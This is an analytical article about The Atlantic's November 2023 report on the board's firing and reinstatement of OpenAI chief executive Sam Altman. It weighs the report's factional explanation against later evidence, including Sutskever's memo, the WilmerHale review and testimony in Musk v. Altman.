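# "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI": The Atlantic's November 2023 report on the firing of Sam Altman

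## OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI," by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, on 19 November 2023. Two days earlier, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, with little explanation. Hao and Warzel spoke to ten current and former employees and traced the firing to a struggle inside the company over how fast to turn its research into products. Altman returned as chief executive two days after the article appeared.

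### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) explained that researchers who owed nobody a financial return could concentrate on doing good with their work. The founders couldn't predict when human-level AI would arrive, but when it did, they wanted there to be a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired the laboratory. Its funders committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

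OpenAI set out its purpose more formally in a 2018 charter. Its stated mission is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act largely on its own and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. This would typically apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, reasoning that advocating for safety would not be enough, so employees could cite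 the charter to support either slowing down or building faster.

Staying at the cutting edge cost far more than the founders had planned for. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while serving its mission. So it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

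The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. OpenAI, which then had about 100 employees, said in the same announcement that it could build the most value by working exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products".

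By November 2023, ChatGPT, released a year earlier, was a very large commercial product, and OpenAI was in talks to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Time reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary's equity, but had no seat on the board. In an interview that year, Altman had suggested that Microsoft could control OpenAI only by unplugging the servers it rented to the company. Karen Brenner, a law and business specialist, told Fortune (2023) that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally".

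According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganization announced in October 2025 has since turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission) and given its shareholders ordinary stock instead of capped returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company.

### The directors and the vocabulary

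In early November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members, three of whom had co-founded OpenAI and worked there. Altman, who had earlier run the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had been chief executive since 2019. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, was president and chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever, known for his research on neural networks at the University of Toronto and Google, was chief scientist.

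The other three were the independent directors, who did not work at the company or hold equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Time noted that McCauley and Toner both had ties to effective altruism organizations. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

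OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove another director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so removal took four votes, and the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to act against Altman and Brockman. The board had been larger before the departures of Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, whom OpenAI had listed as directors in 2019, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who joined after that.

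Mira Murati was the chief technology officer but not a director. She had joined in 2018 after working at Tesla. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, she had led the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E.

Accounts of the crisis also use the terms *alignment* and *existential risk*. Alignment is the work of making AI models behave as people intend, and OpenAI had a team researching it. Part of that team worried about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that people who take this risk seriously point to how hard it would be to control a superintelligent system precisely. One of the concerns about AGI that OpenAI listed in 2019 was that machines might pursue goals their operators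 had specified badly.

*Trust and safety* is the technology industry's name for the more immediate work of stopping people from misusing a product. At OpenAI, the trust and safety staff dealt with problems such as fraud and abuse by people already using its models. News stories often use "safety" for both kinds of work, although the people doing them often had different fears.

### From DevDay to the firing

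On 6 November 2023 OpenAI held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco. Its main announcement was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) as a cheaper and more capable version of its best model. Crouse (2023) reported in *OpenAI DevDay* that the company also introduced "GPTs", specialized versions of ChatGPT, and a tool to help developers build AI applications. Altman told the audience that more than 92% of Fortune 500 companies were customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined him on stage and thanked him for "building something magical". Demand soon exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity, and within days Altman paused new sign-ups for the paid version of ChatGPT.

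On Thursday 16 November, Altman spoke as OpenAI's chief executive at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. That evening Sutskever texted him asking to talk the next day. The following account comes largely from Brockman's posts on X, as reported in Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend*. At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and they told him he was fired. About twenty minutes later Sutskever asked Brockman to join a call, where Brockman learned that he had lost his seat on the board but could keep his job.

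OpenAI (2023) announced the decision publicly at about 12:30. It said that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board", which had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to OpenAI, this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, and the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The directors gave no example of something Altman had said or withheld. They named Murati interim chief executive, thanked Altman for his contributions and restated their commitment to the mission. Microsoft had learned of the decision one minute before the public.

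Brockman resigned that evening, and so did three senior researchers.

### What the public knew on 19 November

When The Atlantic published its article on Sunday, the board's announcement was still the only official explanation. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press the day after the firing, reported that OpenAI had declined to say what Altman had allegedly not been candid about. At a staff meeting on Friday, Sutskever had seemed to imply that the firing might return OpenAI to its original mission, according to a report in the technology publication The Information that Tech Brew repeated. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees in a memo that the board was not accusing Altman of malfeasance. He attributed the removal to a "breakdown in communication".

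The public also knew that the board was under pressure to reverse itself. Time reported that investors were pushing for Altman's return and that some were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to get the directors to resign. On Saturday night, many executives and employees posted heart emojis on X in support of Altman. On Sunday, he went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, on the condition that the directors who had fired him step down, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. that day.

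Nobody outside the talks knew how they would end until late that night. Over the next two days, the staff sent their letter, Sutskever changed sides and Altman returned.

### The board's memo, the staff letter and Altman's return

The directors stayed on, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, making him the second interim chief executive in three days. They also sent the staff a memo, signed by all four, which is quoted in *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a New York Times story reprinted by Deccan Herald. The directors wrote that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that he had lost their trust. Their wording went a little further than Friday's, but they again cited no specific incident.

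Within hours, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new advanced AI research team. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Sources disagree on the date of this offer because of the time difference between the coasts. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) puts the post just before 3 a.m. on Monday in the eastern United States, when it was still Sunday in California.

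On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees used the offer to threaten the board in an open letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces in full. They wrote that the directors' conduct had shown they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. The company's leaders, they said, had asked many times for specific facts behind the allegations, but the directors had "never provided any written evidence". They also alleged that the directors had said OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for everyone, unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

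Nearly 500 employees had signed the letter when Neowin published it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Murati signed. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the firing three days earlier and was now calling for his own resignation from the board. That left only the three independent directors on the board resisting the letter's demands. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote on X that morning, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

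Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days on the events that led to the firing. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

At about 10 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would also serve, as would D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep a seat. Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in messages to staff the following week. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Brockman also returned. Sutskever left the board, and Altman wrote that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at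 the company. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Taylor also announced a review of the events, and in December he and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

The directors who had fired Altman gave no further details of their accusation that week. An Associated Press explainer of 23 November, which Fortune ran as *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), still described his exit as "mostly unexplained". Three days later Hendrix (2023), the editor of Tech Policy Press, wrote that the board's reasons remained unclear. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that on 8 December the board was still declining to elaborate, now citing the review. Reporters had to find the reasons themselves, mostly from anonymous sources.

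## What the report said and whom it drew on

Karen Hao, who wrote the report with Charlie Warzel, had covered OpenAI since its early years. She interviewed Brockman and Sutskever a few months after they and Altman created the capped-profit subsidiary. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview she gave soon after Altman's return, she recalled that they had been "very sincere" about it. They thought they had found a clever way to raise money without giving up the mission.

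Her profile of the company, which MIT Technology Review published in 2020, was much more sceptical. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, Hao described a laboratory whose search for funding had drawn it further and further from its founding principles. She also reported complaints that OpenAI overstated its results and had overdramatized the language model GPT-2 by withholding its code. Hao later joined The Wall Street Journal and was covering China's technology industry from Hong Kong when ChatGPT came out. She left that job to write a book about OpenAI, and by November 2023 she was also a contributing writer at The Atlantic.

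When the board fired Altman, Hao had been reporting for more than three years on the conflict between OpenAI's mission and its need for money. That work gave her contacts and background that few reporters could have put together in a weekend. It also meant she already had an explanation for the firing when the directors offered none.

Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, worked on the immediate crisis. On *Inside the OpenAI Meltdown*, a podcast episode with both reporters, Thompson (2023) introduced him as having spent the past few days texting and talking with OpenAI employees. The day after the firing, Warzel was already leaning towards explaining it as a conflict between factions. In a post on the social network Threads, copied on 18 November in *My precious* (fromjason, 2023), he wrote about people "laser focused on the doomer elements of AI", meaning its potential for catastrophe,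 and suggested they might not have thought through the human and financial side of firing Altman and angering Microsoft. He based this on "some internal convos". It is unclear from the post whether several employees volunteered the same account or Warzel put it together himself from what they told him.

Hao and Warzel (2023) interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees for *Inside the chaos at OpenAI* and named none of them, explaining that all ten feared repercussions for speaking candidly to the press. Altman and Sutskever did not respond to requests for comment. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, noted that Hao's research for her book also informed the piece. The Atlantic updated it the day after publication to add the news that Altman was going to Microsoft.

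### From a rushed launch to overstretched staff

Hao and Warzel began their story in the autumn of 2022, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, its most powerful language model to date. Word then spread inside the company that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was developing a chatbot. In November, according to three people who worked at OpenAI at the time, its leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. There was no time to build one from scratch, so the company put a chat interface on an existing model, GPT-3.5.

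Executives presented ChatGPT's release as a "low-key research preview", not a product launch. They argued that it would show how people used a chatbot and so help with GPT-4. Some employees were uneasy about the rush, because preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the company and its tools for monitoring users were unfinished. Others expected little trouble from a model that OpenAI had already tested.

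ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022, and many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, didn't notice. Willison highlighted the passage where one employee described a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced a million users within five days. Employees had "low-key research preview" printed on laptop stickers.

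The account of the betting pool comes from one anonymous person, but employees later confirmed under their own names that the company had expected very little of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT just turned one*, an anniversary article for Business Insider, Teo quoted a post by OpenAI employee William Fedus, who wrote that outsiders probably thought the staff were joking, "but this actually was our 'low-key research preview'". Brockman posted that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

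Hao and Warzel argued that this unexpected success upset an uneasy balance. OpenAI had long had factions, which Altman called "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, but they had managed to work together. They wrote that ChatGPT sent the company "in polar-opposite directions". It sped up the race to make profitable products and put heavy pressure on the company's computers and on the employees who assessed risks.

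Hao explained the two reactions more fully in a 22 November interview with Hendrix for the Tech Policy Press podcast. Some people had joined OpenAI because they were excited about developing products. Others believed the nonprofit made it different from other technology companies, and that it could "slam the brakes" on commercialization if necessary. The first group saw ChatGPT's popularity as proof of how much money the technology could make, and wanted to release more products while OpenAI was the most talked-about start-up in Silicon Valley. The second group saw 100 million people using a tool in ways nobody had planned, some of them abusive, and concluded they had been right to worry.

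One of the ten employees told the reporters that after ChatGPT, OpenAI could no longer present itself as "an idealistic research lab" because it now had paying users who expected immediate service. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) quoted the remark in its account of how the launch had divided the company.

The article gives the most detail on how this growth affected the staff. OpenAI moved computing power from research to ChatGPT, but its servers still crashed repeatedly. The traffic-monitoring tool also kept failing, so employees struggled to see how people were using the chatbot. Safety teams wanted to slow down, while the product side hired hundreds of people. It also released a paid version of ChatGPT, a way for businesses to build the chatbot into their own software, and, in March 2023, GPT-4.

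Fraud then rose sharply as users opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit for each one. Managers reassigned some of the already small trust-and-safety staff from other kinds of abuse to fraud. Some employees struggled with their mental health. Communication was so poor that people learned a colleague had been fired only when their name disappeared from Slack, the company's messaging system.

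Many members of the alignment team, whose work included keeping models from giving toxic or false answers, thought OpenAI had released GPT-4, and built it into other products, too quickly. They believed their safety work on it had been insufficient. Hao and Warzel wrote that these members included a growing number who feared existential risk from more advanced models.

These details fit the article's two camps less neatly than its summary implies. Someone chasing fraudulent accounts with too few colleagues and a broken monitoring tool could want a slower pace without believing that AI might destroy humanity. Many of the uneasy alignment researchers may not have believed it either, since the article described those who feared this as one part of a larger group. The employees gave the most detail about how the company had grown faster than its capacity to manage its products, and treating that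 as a contest between two ideologies requires a further inference.

### Sutskever and the split among the leaders

Hao and Warzel wrote that, among OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman encouraged commercialization, while Sutskever increasingly doubted that the company was keeping to its mission. They named Geoffrey Hinton as their source for how Sutskever's views had changed. Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate at the University of Toronto and remained close to him, told them that the rapid progress of OpenAI's language models had made Sutskever more confident that AGI would arrive soon, and so more concerned with preventing its dangers.

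Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told the reporters that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He constantly told people to "feel the AGI", and at the company's 2022 holiday party he led employees in chanting the phrase. Staff also made a "Feel the AGI" Slack emoji.

The other story was about a 2023 off-site event for OpenAI's leaders. Sutskever had commissioned a local artist to make a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, and he set it on fire. The reporters said the gesture symbolized OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) repeated the story and its attribution to "two people familiar with the event", a phrase that can cover people who heard about the burning from a colleague as well as people who watched it.

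Hao described Sutskever more gently in her interview with Hendrix. Employees had called him the "chief emoji officer" because he reacted with so many emoji to colleagues' messages he liked. He had been intense about ideas since his student days, and he talked about building a "human-loving" superintelligence. Hao explained that the slogan "Feel the AGI" summed up that hope. The effigy in the party anecdote expresses a fear of AI going wrong, but the employees chanting the slogan were celebrating a technology they were working to build, so the story is weak evidence that Sutskever wanted to slow it down.

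Sutskever's official work was a better indication of his concerns. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, co-led by Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Hao and Warzel contrasted this with the products OpenAI kept releasing. The image generator DALL·E 3 came out soon afterwards, and in November Altman introduced customizable GPTs at DevDay, after which the company had a series of outages. Altman was also telling audiences about further advances and reportedly looking for money to start a computer-chip company.

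The reporters described the firing as "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a line Goudarzi (2023) quoted in *A tale of two camps* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. One group shared Silicon Valley's usual optimism about technology and was "energized by rapid commercialization". The other feared that AI was an existential risk and wanted to control it with extreme caution.

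### The argument about power

Hao and Warzel ended without siding with either camp. They argued that the weekend had shown how few people have any say over what may be the most consequential technology of the age. Wealthy optimists, people convinced of AI's dangers and very large companies were fighting over its future behind closed doors. The reporters considered this a telling failure for a company with "open" in its name.

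Three days later Hao told Hendrix that this was the most important lesson of the crisis. She said that whether Altman stayed or left made little difference to the great majority of people, who had "zero say, zero participation" and could only watch. She objected that three board members (four had in fact voted for the firing) could change the direction of AI development. She also called Nadella "the hidden king in all of this". Microsoft sold its cloud services partly on the promise of access to OpenAI's models, and Hao read its job offer to Altman and Brockman as a way to assure customers and shareholders that the access would continue.

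She also drew a lesson for governments from President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few weeks earlier. She supported its requirements on testing and discrimination, but thought its provisions on existential risk showed how much officials had relied on AI companies, particularly OpenAI, for advice on how to regulate them. Someone in Washington had told her that officials always consult the companies first, then ask who else to talk to. Each office chooses for itself whom else to consult, so the companies are the only ones every office hears from.

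This argument about power needs much less evidence than the article's explanation of the firing. It would hold whether the directors acted out of fear of AI or because Altman misled them. A handful of people made the decision without telling the public why, and other small groups then negotiated to reverse it. All of that was already public by the time Hao spoke to Hendrix.

### What the employees could know

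The article bases its explanation of the firing on what ten current and former employees could see. They could describe missed warnings, crashing servers, exhausted colleagues and arguments over releases at first hand, and several of the article's claims rest on two or three people whose accounts agreed. The employees were anonymous, and Hao and Warzel did not reveal how many still worked at OpenAI, which teams they belonged to or when the others had left, so it is harder to judge how representative they were. Ten people were also a small sample for a company with about 770 employees, and those most troubled by its direction may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter who was writing a critical book about it.

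Current employees had a stake in the outcome as well. Hao told Big Think that pay at OpenAI averaged roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year by Bloomberg's figures, perhaps 60% of it in stock. Some employees had bought houses based on that income, and others needed their jobs to keep their visas. These pressures don't make their accounts of 2022 and 2023 false, but the people Warzel was texting that weekend were frightened, angry and short of sleep, and had good reason to want a simple explanation of what the board had done.

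The report's sources could say very little about the board itself. Employees learned of the firing at about the same time as everyone else, Hao told Big Think, and the directors never really explained it to them. Three of the four directors who voted for it didn't work at OpenAI. An employee might have known from daily contact that Sutskever was worried about the pace of commercialization, but would have had no comparable way to know what D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner thought, or what the four told one another before they voted.

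Hao and Warzel wrote that they still did not know exactly why the board had fired Altman. They also reported Lightcap's memo to the staff, in which he denied malfeasance and ruled out OpenAI's safety practices as a reason. That is awkward for an account based on a dispute over safety, although Lightcap was not on the board either. The reporters did claim to know that a stark divide over the company's direction had marked the previous year. But by calling the firing the "culmination" of that divide, they gave a cause with more confidence than their admission allowed.

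Hao's conversation with Hendrix shows the same tension. She first explained that the leaders had clashed and "the board ended up actioning on it". A few minutes later he asked whether it was still true that nobody knew exactly why Altman had been fired. "That's 100% correct," she replied. "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She added that there had been many leaks to the press, but that it was unclear who was behind the resulting stories. She thought reporters had established the sequence of events.

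Hao also seemed unsure about Sutskever. When Hendrix brought up the chant at the holiday party and asked about Sutskever's role, she answered that it was "unclear if he initiated" it. If she meant the chant, she was backing away from the article, which had stated plainly that he led it. She was more probably talking about the firing, because Hendrix had introduced the question by describing Sutskever as one of the people behind the move to oust Altman, and Hao had already wondered aloud whether he was "a central player or just the messenger". In that case the anecdote stands as published, but her doubt concerns a much larger part of the story. The factional explanation connects the conflict among the staff to the board's vote mainly through Sutskever, and Hao did not know whether he had started the effort to remove Altman or joined one that others had begun.

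Some employees she interviewed also had a complaint that had little to do with the speed of commercialization. She told Big Think that some loved working for Altman, but others were nervous because they found it hard to tell what he really believed. A few called him "a little bit duplicitous". This complaint is closer than anything about factions to the only reason the directors had given publicly, that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

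## How the report's explanation compares with other evidence

Hao and Warzel attributed the firing to a split within OpenAI, in which a camp that feared AI turned against one that wanted to sell it. The directors had said that Altman was not honest with them, but gave no examples. Most of the people involved have since talked, several of them under oath, and some of what they wrote to one another in 2022 and 2023 has become public. On the whole, this evidence favours the directors' explanation. But some of the dishonesty they alleged was about safety reviews, so the two explanations partly overlap.

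### Denials from OpenAI

In a memo to staff the morning after the firing, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out safety and OpenAI's financial, business, security and privacy practices as reasons. He wrote that executives had questioned the board several times, but the firing had surprised him as much as anyone, so he could only pass on what the directors had told him. He also needed to calm employees and customers, and news of a safety problem would have alarmed them.

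Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied it too. In a post on X on 20 November 2023, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. Shear had asked the directors for their reasons. But he was trying to stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft, and he can't have seen much proof, because he soon threatened to resign unless the board produced some. His denial of a "specific" disagreement also doesn't rule out a more general unease about where Altman was taking the company.

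The denial most relevant to the factional explanation came in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, security, finances or "the pace of development". They concluded that the board's 17 November announcement had stated its reasons accurately. They also judged that the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

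OpenAI wrote that summary itself and released it when it announced that Altman was rejoining the board. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the lawyers briefed Bret Taylor and Larry Summers orally and never produced a written report. Several people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency, while Taylor and some of the lawyers defended it as thorough and independent. Without a written report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers decided that the pace of development played no part.

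Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had lost their board seats, had no such reason to protect the company. They could have said that they fired Altman for moving too fast. Instead they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They disagreed with the new board about whether Altman should stay, but both sides described the firing as a matter of trust.

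### Toner, Hagey and Hao's book

Toner gave her first detailed account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that executives had brought the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

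Toner was one of four people who knew firsthand why the board had acted. She was also defending a decision that had cost her her board seat, and she accused Altman of misleading other directors beforehand to push her out. Her complaint that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT's launch has some support from Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time. Zilis later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not neutral either, because she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The launch is also central to The Atlantic's account, which instead attributes the trouble to the launch's speed and what followed.

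Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published her own account of the firing in March 2025, ahead of her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. She reported that Altman told the directors a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that when Toner asked for proof, she found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told Sutskever McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said.

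Much of Hagey's reporting, like The Atlantic's, relied on unnamed people, but Sutskever, who had not spoken to her, was later questioned under oath about two sentences of it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow Altman's replacement. He said yes, and explained that he had needed a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". Asked whether he had expected the employees to cheer, he said no and added that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but the one Sutskever corrected was about how he had expected other people to feel, which someone telling the story second-hand could easily exaggerate.

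Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, came out in May 2025 and drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. It repeats much of the Atlantic article, including the story of colleagues vanishing from Slack, with more detail and a few changes. In the article, the highest bet on ChatGPT's first week was 100,000 users. In the book, employees bet on the first weekend, with guesses in the thousands and tens of thousands, and 100,000 is the number of users the infrastructure team prepared for. Hao also writes that the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot was misleading, because Anthropic was not about to release one. That makes OpenAI's rush look worse but doesn't change the claim that the rumour caused it.

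The book can't confirm the article independently, because Hao wrote both and probably used some of the same sources. It does show that she still believed these stories after another year and a half of reporting. It also gives the complaints about Altman's honesty, and the executives who made them, a much larger part in the firing than the article did.

### Sutskever's memo and the testimony

The most useful evidence dates from before the firing, when nobody had a decision to defend yet. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever was asked about the memo on 1 October 2025 in a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the directors, most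 likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots after he described his concerns to them. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever didn't check them with the other people involved. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He was repeating what Murati had told him about a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He had named several people the directors might want to talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

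Sutskever's testimony is more credible on the main point because he confirmed what he had written about OpenAI's chief executive despite having reasons to play it down. He said he still held a financial stake in the company, which had grown in value, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes and other papers connected with Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single decisive incident, and many of the examples were small, such as offering two people the same job. Amodei runs a competitor and Sutskever has since founded one, but both wrote about Altman's behaviour while they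 were still his colleagues.

The jury in Musk v. Altman heard from most of the central figures in May 2026. Musk was seeking $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and his lawyers wanted Altman to look untrustworthy. According to CBS News, Toner testified by video that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and warnings from senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

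Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said her criticism was "completely management related". She had not wanted the board to remove him, and had pressed the directors to justify the decision more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. She was running a rival AI company when she testified, so she had something to gain from damaging Altman, but her testimony was also awkward for the directors.

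When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived people, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. He has attributed the criticism to avoiding conflict too much. Someone who hates conflict may well tell two colleagues opposite things without meaning to deceive either. The witnesses saw the contradictions firsthand but had to infer his intent.

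A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman or whether he had lied to it.

The testimony also helps explain why The Atlantic's sources knew so little about the directors' reasons. Sutskever said he had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it, except probably Murati. Toner said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Murati later signed the staff letter, which complained that the directors had never provided written evidence. An employee could therefore have worked closely with both Sutskever and Murati and still known only about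 the quarrel over products.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

One allegation in the memo shows how hard it is to separate honesty from safety. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed models before release. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, the model it would announce at DevDay. According to Murati, Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need DSB review. She asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she sent the model to the DSB.

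Murati was asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no. Peters, who reported her testimony, didn't name the model, but Sutskever's memo covers the same disagreement among the same people, and OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter" when questioning Sutskever. Farrow and Marantz also published Kwon's written reply to Murati from the time, in which he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

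Murati gave her screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in the memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her about Kwon's opinion. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. In his deposition he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Nothing he had learned since had changed his mind about what happened, though he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

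A more serious version of the story came up at the trial, when Molo asked an expert on nonprofits to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If Murati is right, the review did take place, because she made sure of it. Her account still has Altman making a false statement about legal advice to the executive responsible for the technology. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or remembered a conversation about something else. Kwon's reply supports Murati's account that Kwon had not given the advice, but it doesn't show whether Altman knew that.

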